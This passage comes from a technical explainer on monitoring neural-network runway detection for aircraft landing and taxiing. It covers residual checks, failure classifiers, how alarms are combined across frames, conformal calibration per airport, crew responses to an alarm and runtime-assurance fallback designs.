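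The false-alarm rate depends on accurate standard deviations. Valentin and colleagues found that their standard deviations were about 20% too small, which would raise the rate from 1% to about 4%. If an unfamiliar airport doubled the errors and left the predicted standard deviations unchanged, the monitor would reject 32% of images. The monitor can therefore respond to an unfamiliar airport, provided the errors of the four corners are independent.

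To test it, the researchers imitated a common mistake in which the network places the far end of the runway too close, in their example by 184 m. They applied the same shift to every validation image. The statistics for the shifted predictions were clearly separate from those for the unaltered ones, which closely followed the chi-squared distribution. The main text could be read as saying that all four corners moved, but the plot's caption mentions only the far end, and shifting all four together would have left no residual.

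A rough calculation suggests that even this mistake should be hard to detect from far away. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 2,600 pixels views a runway 3,000 m long and 45 m wide from 3,000 m away and 157 m up. Moving the far end 184 m closer lowers it by about 2 pixels in the image and widens it by 0.6 pixels. A pose 5 m lower, with the pitch changed by 0.1 degrees, explains the 2 pixels. That leaves only the 0.6 pixels as evidence, which is less than the network's typical standard deviation of about 1 pixel. Valentin and colleagues do not break down their result by distance, so it is unclear how well the separation holds at long range.

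The test also doesn't measure performance on unseen runways. Its training and validation images came from a random split of LARD's training set, which has about 450 images per runway, so almost every runway must appear in both groups. The small corner errors and well-calibrated uncertainties therefore apply to runways that the network was trained on.

### Errors that match another pose

For small errors, corner positions change almost linearly with the pose. Let *x* hold the six pose values, measured from a nearby reference pose, and let *z* hold the eight predicted corner coordinates, measured from where that pose would put them and divided by their standard deviations. The 8 × 6 matrix *H* gives the change in each coordinate for a change in each pose value, and *e* is the network's error:

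*z* = *Hx* + *e*

The least-squares pose is *x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*, and the residual is

*r* = *z* − *Hx̂* = [*I* − *H*(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ]*e*

The true pose has dropped out, so the residual depends only on the error. Now suppose that *e* = *Hδ*, where *δ* is some change of pose. Substituting this gives

*r* = *Hδ* − *Hδ* = 0 and *x̂* = *x* + *δ*

The estimated pose is wrong by *δ*, but the corners fit it perfectly. No threshold can detect the error, because the statistic is the same as it would be without it.

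Six of the eight independent directions in which *e* can point have this form. If every direction were equally likely, only a quarter of the squared error would appear in the residual on average. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corners' errors become correlated and cannot detect the fault at all if the errors are perfectly correlated.

The check needs more measurements than the pose's six unknowns. Three corners supply only six coordinates, so they leave no residual. The Daedalean extractor also outputs six parameters, and each combination corresponds to one pose, so the check cannot work there. Adding the runway's edges and centreline, as Fritsch and colleagues do, would supply more measurements. Errors of the form *Hδ* would still pass, but to produce one, the network would have to misplace the lines consistently with the corners.

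That could easily happen at an unfamiliar runway, where one misleading feature may affect every corner and line at once. The clearest case is a parallel runway of the same size. If the network marks the corners of that runway instead, every measurement fits a real runway, and the calculated pose is wrong by the distance between the two. Valentin and colleagues (2026) report that airports with parallel runways supply about 64% of LARD 2.0. They indicate which runway the network should use by painting a small coloured block in the corner of the image.

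### Measurements that would expose the error

An independent sensor can reveal a wrong pose only if it measures something that the error changes. If the sensor measures *Cx*, it differs from the camera by *Cδ*, which must be large compared with the uncertainty of both. The examples below assume level ground and a correct database.

| Mistake | Error in the pose | Residual from four corners | What would expose it |
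|---|---|---|---|
| Marks an identical parallel runway 400 m to the right | 400 m sideways | None | Sideways position |
| Places both ends of the runway 184 m too close | 184 m in distance | None | Distance to the runway |
| Takes 60 m of pavement for a 45 m runway | Distance and height too small | Some, because the length no longer fits | Height or speed |

A satellite position accurate to 10 m would immediately reveal either of the first two errors, but a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, would not, because the height is correct in both.

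In the third case, the Daedalean design would leave no residual, since it takes only the runway's width from the database to set the scale. It would underestimate both distance and height by 25%. At a height of 157 m, the error is 39 m, which an altimeter should detect. An inertial unit could also reveal the error, because an aircraft approaching at 70 m/s would seem to close on the runway at only 52.5 m/s. Comparing speeds would not reveal the first two errors, because a constant offset does not change the apparent speed.

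Valentin and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that corner errors above two pixels may shift the estimated pose by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. Balduzzi and colleagues class undetected wrong guidance during an autonomous landing as catastrophic and call for an independent cross-check against other sensors. Like the cone check, this cross-check is hardest to provide when satellite navigation has failed.

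### Judging by where the aircraft ends up

A large pose error may be harmless if the aircraft can correct it in time, while a small one near the runway's edge may be dangerous. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) therefore defines failure by where the aircraft goes. It extends *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, the taxiing study with two new airports.

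A simulated Cessna taxis at 5 m/s, and a fixed rule turns the taxiing network's estimates into steering. For each starting state, the researchers calculate

*V* = the smallest margin to the runway's edge over the next 10 seconds

If *V* is zero or negative, the aircraft reaches or crosses the edge, and the image from that starting state counts as a failure. The set of all such states is the backward reachable tube. To calculate it, the researchers rendered images for about a million states, recorded the steering each image produced, and trained a second network to approximate *V*. This took about 15 hours, and they estimated that simulating every journey separately would have taken 70 days.

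In these results, failure was only loosely related to poor visibility. From one starting state, the aircraft left the runway in the morning because the network mistook a side marking for the centreline. At night, the marking was too dark for the network to make this error, and the aircraft taxied safely. From another starting state, the aircraft failed at night because the network could not detect the real centreline.

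Chakraborty and colleagues compared these failures with three other ways of labelling images:

- Large prediction errors included some that the steering corrected, and missed small errors that led the aircraft off the runway.
- Disagreement among five networks missed states where all five were confidently wrong, and marked some safe states as failures.
- SCOD, the method based on the network's weights, did better than both but still missed many failures.

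They then trained a classifier to recognise failure images and used it to trigger a fallback. One version replaced the network's estimate with a noisy satellite position, which greatly reduced the number of unsafe states. The other slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for every rejected image until the view was safe again or the aircraft stopped. This reduced the share of unsafe states from 25.75% to 14.83%. The full system could process 25 images a second, so stopping would take 20 seconds, twice the period over which they judged safety. Firmer braking might therefore prevent more failures.

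As in the earlier study, the tests took place in the evening at the three airports used for training and two new ones. The researchers set a threshold meant to catch 99.5% of failures. Each pair of figures gives the result for clear skies first, then overcast.

| Airport | In the classifier's training data | Failures caught | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5%, 98.3% | 90.5%, 94.8% |
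| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9%, 99.8% | 94.3%, 97.9% |
| Eielson | Yes | 99.2%, 98.7% | 98.8%, 98.9% |
| Newark | No | 98.1%, 98.8% | 89.0%, 91.1% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.9%, 99.9% | 72.3%, 70.1% |

Recall at San Francisco was almost perfect, but more than a quarter of all its images were false alarms, in which the classifier raised an alert even though the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. The classifier missed the 99.5% target at Newark and at two of the training airports, so the change to evening was enough to break the guarantee. The threshold came from conformal prediction, whose guarantee requires the test images to be exchangeable with the calibration images, and the evening images were not. Recalibrating with images from the test conditions raised Newark's recall to 98.7% and 99.3%, but also produced more false alarms.

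Yellow lines on one test runway caused the taxiing network to fail, and the classifier often did not predict these failures. None of the classifier's training runways had yellow lines. A monitor trained to recognise failures has its own training distribution, so an unfamiliar airport can cause errors in both the monitor and the network it checks.

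## From frame scores to one alarm per approach

A threshold that works for single images can fail for a landing, because the monitor applies it hundreds of times. A 90-second approach produces 540 images at the Daedalean camera's rate of six a second. Suppose the threshold causes a false alarm, meaning here a rejection at a familiar airport, on 1% of images. If the images were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the approach would be

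1 − 0.99⁵⁴⁰ = 99.6%

The monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.002% per image to raise a false alarm on only 1% of approaches. Dario and colleagues treat every image separately, so their figure for lost availability is also a rate per image, and the rate per approach could be very different.

### How many independent images an approach contains

Successive images of an approach look alike, so their scores are correlated. If all 540 scores were identical, the false-alarm rate per approach would equal the per-image rate of 1%. The true rate is between 1% and 99.6%.

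Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long errors persist in their runway extractor. From the correlation ρ(*t*) between the error in one frame and the error *t* frames later, they calculated the integrated autocorrelation time, 1 + 2Σρ(*t*). This is roughly how far apart two errors must be to be independent. Over the real approaches in the training set, it was 2.7 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the parameter. Novelty scores may behave differently, but 3 seconds is a reasonable approximation. A 90-second approach then contains about 30 independent samples. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the approach is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

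That figure is probably too low. Satellite navigation has the same problem, because its requirements cover a period of flight but its tests apply to single samples. *Evaluating integrity and continuity over time in advanced RAIM* links the two through a "number of effective samples". A common shortcut is to divide the period by the correlation time, as above, but Dunik and Orejas (2024) show in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* that this is too optimistic. Their example has one sample a second for 15 seconds and noise that stays correlated for about 100 seconds. The shortcut gives one effective sample, while their correction implies about three.

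The shortcut works for averages, but an alarm depends on peaks, and small fluctuations between frames give the score extra chances to cross the threshold. Suppose familiar scores follow a Gaussian distribution, and each score keeps 89% of the previous one's deviation from the average and adds fresh noise. The correlation time is then 3 seconds, but a 1% false-alarm rate per image still produces a false alarm on roughly 80% of approaches.

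Aviation limits are far stricter than any of these figures. For satellite-guided approaches down to 200 feet, Dunik and Orejas give a limit of 8 interruptions per million 15-second periods, or about 1 in 20,000 over 90 seconds.

### Four ways to combine frames

A monitor can wait for several frames to agree before it raises an alarm:

- A *k*-out-of-*n* rule raises an alarm when at least *k* of the last *n* scores exceed the threshold.
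- A running average compares the mean of the last *n* scores with a threshold.
- A cumulative sum starts at zero and changes with each frame to max(0, *S* + score − δ). The allowance δ lies between typical familiar and unfamiliar scores, so *S* grows only while scores stay high.
- A martingale test, like that of Cai and Koutsoukos, starts a running total at 1 and multiplies it by a factor such as 0.5/√*p* for each frame's p-value.

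The invented example below compares the rules' delays. Frames from familiar airports have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 rejects 1% of them. Frames from an unfamiliar airport score a steady 4, and frames during two seconds of glare at a familiar airport score 10. Each rule starts from a run of zeros. The p-value is 0.01 for both the unfamiliar airport and the glare.

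| Rule | Alarm at the unfamiliar airport | Response to glare |
|---|---|---|
| Any frame above 2.33 | First frame | False alarm |
| 36 of the last 54 frames above 2.33 | After 6 s | None |
| Average of the last 54 frames above 2.33 | After 5.3 s | None |
| Cumulative sum above 70, with δ = 2 | After 6 s | False alarm after 1.5 s |
| Martingale above 1,000, every frame | After 0.8 s | False alarm after 0.8 s |
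| Martingale above 1,000, one frame every 3 s | After 12 s | None |

At 70 m/s, the aircraft travels 420 m along the approach during a 6-second delay and 840 m during a 12-second delay. The cumulative sum reacts to glare because a few extreme scores can push it past the alarm threshold. Capping each score at 4 would prevent this without delaying the alarm at the unfamiliar airport.

*Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) compares two of these rules, the moving average and the cumulative sum, on satellite signals. In a numerical example that allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm, only the moving average also met the limit on missed detections. The comparison uses theoretical bounds, so the cumulative sum may do better in practice than its bound suggests.

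Frames that agree provide little extra evidence if they come from the same moment. Balduzzi and colleagues track the runway by counting consecutive detections and misses. If each frame has a 5% chance of missing the runway, their tracker needs 5.84 frames on average, or about a second, to collect five detections in a row. If the chance is 10%, the probability of losing the runway within five minutes is 1.6% when five consecutive misses end the track, and about 1 in 6 million when ten do. They assume for simplicity that frames are independent, and say that a complete assessment would include the correlation between them.

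Suppose instead that scores at familiar airports stay constant for 3 seconds and then change at random. Every false alarm lasts 18 frames, so requiring five consecutive frames still leaves the false alarm rate at 26% per approach. The rule of 36 frames out of 54 requires two high periods close together, which reduces the rate to about 0.6%. A useful rule must therefore span several correlation times.

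### What a martingale guarantees

The factor 0.5/√*p* averages 1 when *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so at a familiar airport the total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses a limit of 1,000, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1 in 1,000 per approach, however long the approach lasts.

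The guarantee fails if the p-values are correlated. Cai and Koutsoukos point out that the total keeps growing over successive camera frames even when the scene is familiar. One of their remedies multiplies only the factors from a short sliding window. The other draws several reconstructions of each image from a variational autoencoder, computes a separate total from them, and passes its logarithm to a cumulative sum.

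They tested both monitors on 200 simulated episodes of emergency braking, in 92 of which the rain became heavier than in training. The monitors detected the change in all 92 and raised false alarms in zero to two of the other 108, depending on the settings. The average detection delay was 12 to 21 frames, about 0.6 to 1 second at 20 frames a second. The test changed the rain rather than the place, and even no false alarms in 108 episodes is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%.

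Martingale tests often look for a change partway through a sequence. An unfamiliar airport is unfamiliar from the first frame, so a test that compared each frame only with earlier frames of the same approach would find no change. The monitor has to compare frame scores with stored scores from other airports instead. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that when the mix of classes changed, only a small fraction of martingales detected a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10%, even when the change came after a short normal period. The tests also could not, in general, distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

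### Passing glare and lasting unfamiliarity

Combining frames works best when the cause of a false alarm passes quickly. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's episodes, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, which raised the score until the car had driven past it. Brief glare also raises the score temporarily, so its effect averages out. But the sea around a reclaimed runway stays in view for much of the approach and can keep adding to the combined score.

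However, a persistently high score doesn't necessarily mean the airport is unfamiliar. Fog can last for the whole approach, and so can glare if the runway faces a low sun. An unfamiliar airport's score may also rise only late in the approach, because a feature such as a wide paved shoulder can be too small to see until the aircraft is close. A long average would then dilute the late rise with earlier, normal scores.

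The landing network's errors can persist across frames for the same reason the novelty score does, and averaging the poses won't remove errors that persist. Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false runway detection. Random ones rarely line up over several frames, but a stretch of road that resembles a runway produces a consistent track. Most of the false detections in their test flights were of the second kind, and waiting for more frames would not have eliminated them.

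False alarms can also be systematic. A familiar airport with one odd but harmless feature may score highly on every frame of every approach. No rule for combining frames can correct that, and recording the same airport for longer can't show how common such airports are.

### Counting airports instead of images

Engineers can avoid modelling the correlation by reducing each recorded approach to one number, such as its highest running average. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* similarly takes one reconstruction error from each run of an aircraft taxiing in a simulator, at the first moment when the network's estimate becomes unreliable, and uses 100 runs to set the threshold. In 900 further runs, the share of missed failures stayed within the calculated bound, and false alarms were close to zero even when the bound was only 5%.

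Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, likewise took one observation from each of 50 simulated manoeuvres that became unsafe, a quarter of a second before the aircraft exceeded its limit. They drew new aircraft parameters for every run, so each run was a new sample of the uncertainty they were studying. In contrast, a hundred approaches to five runways provide a hundred samples of viewpoint, and perhaps of weather, but cover only five places.

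The conformal p-value makes the consequence exact. Conformal prediction, which can also set the margins of a runway's bounding box, ranks a new score among *n* calibration scores:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

Cai and Koutsoukos leave out both 1s, so a score above all the calibration scores gets a p-value of zero, and a single such frame would make the martingale infinite. With the 1s included, the p-value can't fall below 1/(*n* + 1).

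Dario and colleagues set aside 1,458 validation images from only five runways. A monitor that ranked single images could give a p-value as small as 1 in 1,459. But an ordinary new runway is as likely as any of the five to have the highest score, and if it does, nearly all its images may rank at the top. Five runways are therefore too few to support a false-alarm rate per runway below 1 in 6, however many images there are of each.

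Using all 27 runways from training and validation lowers the limit to 1 in 28. Engineers would have to leave out each training runway in turn, as for a nearest-neighbour threshold. For feature scores, they would also have to retrain the landing network without that runway. Leaving runways out in turn would make the guarantee only approximate. Runways at the same airport share their surroundings, so with LARD's 16 training airports the limit is no better than 1 in 17.

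| Target false-alarm rate per airport | Calibration airports needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |

Statisticians have studied the same problem in other grouped data. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, use the example of a medical database with several observations of each patient. One of their methods draws a single observation from each group. When a guarantee is needed, they recommend a method that repeats such draws. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, replace ordinary exchangeability with a form suited to groups. According to *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), their method covers a new observation from an unseen group, as when an aircraft approaches a new airport. These methods use the images from each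 airport more efficiently, but they don't increase the number of airports.

The resulting rate, like the bounding-box guarantee, is an average over airports, so a rate of 1 in 28 could mean that 1 airport in 28 causes a false alarm on every approach. A crew based at that airport would soon stop trusting the monitor.

### How many alarms are genuine

Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar airports are rare. Let *u* be the share of approaches to unfamiliar airports, *d* the share of those that set off an alarm, and *f* the false-alarm rate per approach at familiar airports. The share of alarms that are genuine is

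*ud* / (*ud* + (1 − *u*)*f*)

If 1 approach in 200 is to an unfamiliar airport and the monitor detects 90% of such approaches, then 50 of every 10,000 approaches are to unfamiliar airports, and 45 of those set off an alarm.

| False-alarm rate per approach | False alarms | Genuine alarms | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2,587 | 45 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 28 | 355 | 45 | 11% |
| 1% | about 100 | 45 | 31% |
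| 0.1% | about 10 | 45 | 82% |

A genuine alarm here means only that the airport is unfamiliar, not that the landing network is wrong. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends heavily on where the aircraft flies. For a charter operator that makes 1 in 10 approaches to an unfamiliar airport, 74% of alarms would be genuine at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 28.

If 1 approach in 200 is to an unfamiliar airport, half the alarms are genuine only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than about 0.45%. Supporting that rate requires at least 221 calibration airports. LARD 2.0 has about 260, but its developers set aside roughly half for training, and a threshold high enough to accept all the remaining airports might no longer detect 90% of unfamiliar ones.

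## What the aircraft should do after an alarm

Many alarms will be false ones at familiar airports, so the response must be safe whether or not the alarm is correct. It must also depend on the cause of the alarm, the aircraft's height and whether a pilot is on board.

### Six possible responses

The mildest response is to widen the camera's stated uncertainty, so that the navigation filter gives the camera less weight. This works only if another sensor can provide a good position estimate. In the earlier example of a camera that places the aircraft 20 m too far left, raising its stated standard deviation from 2 m to 20 m cuts the position error from about 19 m to 4 m. But if satellite navigation has failed and the inertial estimate has drifted to a standard deviation of 100 m, the same change leaves the error at about 19 m. Engineers also have to decide how far to widen the uncertainty, and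 a novelty score doesn't measure error in metres.

The system can instead remove its guidance and display a warning, but the pilot then needs a clear view of the runway or another source of guidance. In the Daedalean design, one function decides whether to show any output, based on the uncertainty and the aircraft's position. The main risk is that old guidance stays on the display. When the Daedalean system loses track of a runway, it extrapolates the pose for a short time before it stops, and Balduzzi and colleagues list an extrapolated pose among the possible causes of undetected wrong guidance. The software should therefore remove the guidance immediately after an alarm.

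A third option is to ask the pilot to confirm the runway. The Daedalean display draws the runway's outline over the camera image, and Balduzzi and colleagues argue that if the outline looks right, the position is accurate enough, regardless of what happened inside the network. A pilot could quickly spot an outline drawn around a road, but small errors are harder to see. Valentin and colleagues warned that corner errors above two pixels may shift the pose by hundreds of metres, and a tablet that shows the image at a quarter of its width in pixels would shrink a two-pixel error to half a pixel. A wrong runway width in the database would not change the outline.

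Confirmation also takes the pilot's attention at a busy moment, and a pilot who has dismissed several false alarms may dismiss the next one without looking. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

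Switching to instrument or satellite guidance requires a working receiver, a published procedure for that runway and a crew that prepared for it before the descent. If the camera had been tracking a parallel runway 400 m to the side, the new source would suddenly show the aircraft 400 m off course. There may also be no other guidance available. Balduzzi and colleagues assume an airfield with no instrument landing system and no PAPI (lights beside a runway that show pilots whether they are too high or too low), and camera guidance is most useful at such airfields. Where the camera serves as a backup for satellite navigation, the satellite signal may already have failed.

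The crew can also go around (break off the landing and climb away). This requires engine power, a climb path clear of terrain, and navigation that doesn't depend on the camera. A go-around uses fuel and adds a demanding manoeuvre close to the ground. If the monitor raised a false alarm on 1 in 28 approaches to familiar airports and crews went around every time, they would make about 36 unnecessary go-arounds per 1,000 such approaches.

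Diverting to another airport needs more fuel and a suitable place to land. Neighbouring airports often have similar terrain, so the nearest alternative to an unfamiliar desert airport may be another desert airport. An alternative with landing aids is safer than one chosen only because it is close.

### When a second approach helps

Whether to try again depends mainly on whether the cause of the alarm will still be there.

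| Cause of the alarm | Would a second approach help? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Passing shower | Usually | Go around and try again |
| Glare from a low sun | Perhaps not from the same direction | Use the opposite end of the runway if the wind allows |
| Widespread fog | Not until it lifts | Use instrument guidance or divert |
| Dirty or faulty camera | No, at any airport | Stop using the camera for the rest of the flight |
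| Network tracking the wrong runway | Yes, after a new selection | Go around and select the runway again |
| Unfamiliar airport | No | Land by eye or with other guidance, or divert |

Glare can persist on a second landing attempt because the sun moves only about 2.5 degrees across the sky during a ten-minute circuit.

A single novelty score can't distinguish an unfamiliar airport from bad weather or a camera fault, but several checks together often can. If the airport is in the training data and the image statistics are out of range, the likely cause is weather or the camera. A camera fault should also show up in images taken earlier in the flight. If the airport is not in the training data and the image statistics are normal and the feature score is high, the likely cause is the unfamiliar airport. At an unfamiliar airport in haze, the checks may not identify the cause.

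A second approach also gives evidence about whether the alarm was genuine, if the crew flies it with other guidance while the monitor keeps running. In the earlier example with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 28, only 45 of 400 alarms (11%) were genuine. Suppose every unfamiliar airport sets off the alarm again, but only 1 in 28 false alarms recurs. Then 45 of the 58 repeated alarms (78%) are genuine. This does not hold if false alarms have lasting causes, such as an odd but harmless feature at a familiar airport.

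Unlike a shower, an unfamiliar airport can be identified before take-off. An operator can look up the airport's name, examine earlier images of it or check for alarms on other crews' approaches. The crew can then arrange other guidance or choose another destination without having to decide during the final descent.

### The time left to respond

An aircraft descending at 3 degrees and 140 knots loses 12.4 ft every second. At 3 nautical miles from the runway's near end, it is about 955 ft above the runway and 77 seconds away. The table assumes that the monitor needs 6 seconds to confirm an alarm, as the 36-out-of-54 rule did in the earlier example, and that the crew takes another 10 seconds to notice, understand and act on it. The last column instead uses the 12 seconds that the slowest rule needed.

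| Where the scene becomes unfamiliar | Height and time left | When the alarm sounds | When the crew acts | When the crew acts after a 12-second alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 955 ft, 77 s | 881 ft, 71 s | 757 ft, 61 s | 683 ft, 55 s |
| 2 nautical miles | 637 ft, 51 s | 563 ft, 45 s | 439 ft, 35 s | 365 ft, 29 s |
| 1 nautical mile | 318 ft, 26 s | 244 ft, 20 s | 120 ft, 10 s | 46 ft, 4 s |

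These heights assume a path that meets the ground at the near end of the runway. Real paths usually cross that end at about 50 ft, which adds about 50 ft to every figure.

Airlines commonly require a stabilised approach, with the aircraft on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land, by 1,000 ft in instrument conditions or 500 ft in clear weather. If the approach is not stable by then, the crew goes around. The aircraft reaches 1,000 ft about 3 nautical miles from the runway, so in instrument conditions every alarm in the table sounds after the approach should already be stable.

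In clear weather the crew has slightly more time. The aircraft passes 500 ft about 40 seconds before the runway. If the scene becomes unfamiliar at 3 nautical miles, the aircraft reaches 500 ft 37 seconds later. The alarm and the crew's reaction take 16 of those seconds, which leaves 21 to change to other guidance and settle. If the scene becomes unfamiliar at 2 nautical miles, where the Daedalean system starts to work, the crew acts at 439 ft. A pilot who can see the runway and is already on a stable path can continue by eye. Otherwise the crew should go around.

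On a standard instrument landing, the crew also goes around if they can't see the runway at 200 ft, about 16 seconds before the aircraft reaches it. An alarm fits existing practice if it leaves the crew time to act above that height. In the last row of the table, the crew acts well below 200 ft. This could happen at an airport whose only unusual feature is a paved shoulder that the camera can't make out until late in the approach.

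Slower aircraft have more time to respond. At 70 knots, an aircraft that encounters an unfamiliar scene at 2 nautical miles is still at 538 ft when the crew acts. A drone can avoid the problem by hovering for a few seconds while its network examines the landing site repeatedly, as Torens and colleagues point out.

### Pilot assistance and full autonomy

Balduzzi and colleagues analysed what would happen if parts of their system failed, first with a pilot using the guidance as advice and then with an autopilot following it. They rated each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.

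| Failure | Pilot assistance | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of guidance, announced | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of guidance, unannounced | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, announced | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, unannounced | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of monitoring | Major | Catastrophic |
| Spurious warnings from the monitor | Minor | Minor |

If guidance is lost without an alarm, a pilot on board notices and lands by eye, so the loss matters little. In an autonomous aircraft, the autopilot reverts to holding its attitude or altitude, and a higher-level system has to detect that the landing function has failed. If the guidance is wrong and no alarm is raised, an autonomous aircraft could fly into the ground.

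Both unannounced faults occurred on the Florida flights. The aircraft lost guidance on two approaches to Vero Beach, and the runway database caused slightly wrong guidance. By the ratings above, the loss of guidance would be minor with a pilot and hazardous without one, and the wrong guidance would be major with a pilot and catastrophic without one.

The ratings determine how rigorously engineers have to develop each function, on a scale that runs from level A, the strictest, down to level E. Balduzzi and colleagues assign these levels:

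| Function | Pilot assistance | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the runway | D | D |
| Providing guidance | C | A |
| Monitoring the system | C | A |

On these ratings, a timely alarm turns a catastrophic failure into a minor one. But this depends on assumptions that may not hold at an unfamiliar airport. For pilot assistance, the analysis assumes clear daylight, so that the pilot can land by eye. For full autonomy, it assumes that the aircraft has another way to land, even though the design assumes no landing aids on the ground. If satellite navigation has also failed, neither an announced loss of guidance nor a false alarm is minor.

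The analysis also does not distinguish between phases of flight, so it gives a warning at 100 ft the same rating as one at 600 ft. One planned function would partly address this by using the aircraft's last known position to decide whether a loss of guidance should lead to an aborted landing. Balduzzi and colleagues included the autonomous case only as an example, so its ratings are a starting point for a real safety assessment.

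### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets an aircraft use a function that engineers can't fully verify by pairing it with a backup that they can. The standards organisation ASTM International describes the method in F3269-21. According to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the developers had uncrewed aircraft in mind, but parts of it may suit crewed aircraft, and a human may act as the backup. Applied to a camera landing, the parts would be:

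- The complex function is the landing network and any software that depends on its answers.
- The input manager checks incoming data before the trusted parts use it.
- The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour by the complex function or the aircraft.
- The switch transfers control when the monitor raises an alarm.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft safe, for example by flying an automatic go-around.

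Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same assurance level as the job they protect, which for autonomous landing guidance is level A. A position check in conventional software could plausibly reach that level. A monitor that relies on an autoencoder or a general vision model is itself a learned system, so it has much the same certification problem as the landing network. Engineers could still install one as an extra safeguard, but the safety argument could not depend on it.

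Every operating point needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, engineers have to add it or prohibit operation at that point.

Once the crew acts, stopping a descent of 12.4 ft per second with an upward acceleration of one tenth of gravity uses 24 ft. With the 198 ft lost during the 6-second alarm and the 10-second reaction, the total is 222 ft, before any margin for obstacles. But the Daedalean system provides guidance down to 0.3 nautical miles, where a 3-degree path is only 96 ft up. If the scene first became unfamiliar during the last 10 seconds of camera guidance, a pilot who relied on the alarm could not escape in time. An automatic switch that reacted in 1 second would reduce the height needed to 111 ft. Other remedies are a faster monitor, an independent check on the pose, or a higher limit for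 camera guidance.

Torens and colleagues describe a taxiing system that switches to either a different neural network or a conventional controller when performance degrades. A second network would be a poor backup at an unfamiliar airport if it was trained on the same airports as the first.

Designers also have to decide when the landing network may resume control. Nagarajan and colleagues note that resuming can be desirable once the aircraft is back in its normal operating region, but designers have to prevent rapid switching. Resuming could make sense after a moment of glare high on the approach. At an unfamiliar airport, a score that hovers around the threshold could turn the guidance on and off repeatedly, so it is safer to keep the alarm active for the rest of the approach.

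### Keeping a way out before the alarm

A backup helps only if the aircraft can still reach safety when the alarm sounds. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone address this in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which software repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Their method works as follows:

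1. Engineers choose a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without its camera. For a taxiing aircraft, this means being stopped.
2. They set a limit on the camera's error in normal operation.
3. At each time step, software computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that uses only the other sensors. The fallback has to reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, despite any disturbance or camera error within the limits.
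4. Both plans must begin with the same action, which the vehicle carries out.
5. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the vehicle follows the rest of the fallback plan it has just computed.

Because the normal and fallback plans share their first action, the vehicle can always take that action and still switch to the fallback. If the software can't find a suitable pair of plans, the vehicle has to change what it is doing before anything goes wrong.

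The researchers tested this on a simulated drone that used vision to land. When its vision failed 1.5 seconds into the descent, the drone with a fallback plan flew away safely, but one whose controller made no allowance for vision failure crashed. In another test, a drone had to cross a road on which it could not safely land. It slowed down on the near side until it had a plan that could reach the far side. Another drone, which began looking for a fallback only after the failure, came down on the road. Both tests used a perfect monitor, so they show the value of planning ahead but not how reliable alarms are.

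The taxiing tests described earlier used a realistic monitor. In the runs the researchers show, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback, the aircraft would have failed without it.

An aircraft in the air can't slow to a stop, as the taxiing aircraft in the earlier experiments did, so the recovery set during a landing could be a steady climb that clears all obstacles, flown with inertial sensors, an altimeter and an airspeed sensor. The software would descend only as long as that climb remained possible. At an airfield in a narrow valley, it might not descend below a certain height unless another sensor confirmed the runway's position.

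The guarantee holds only if the alarm comes no later than the first camera error above the limit and the remaining sensors stay accurate throughout. A rule that takes 6 seconds to confirm an alarm would break the first condition if the error passed the limit during that time. The current method also doesn't let the aircraft return to normal operation after an alarm, so a passing shower that triggers one is as disruptive as an unfamiliar airport.

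The method also needs recorded failures to set the alarm. As with calibration airports, a stricter limit requires more of them. Limiting the chance of missing a failure to 10% takes at least 10 recorded failures, and limiting it to 0.1% takes at least 1,000. These failures must come from conditions like those the aircraft will meet in service. The researchers suggest running trials before taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe. That would suit an airline opening a new route, but not a crew diverting to an untested airport.

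### Official requirements in late 2026

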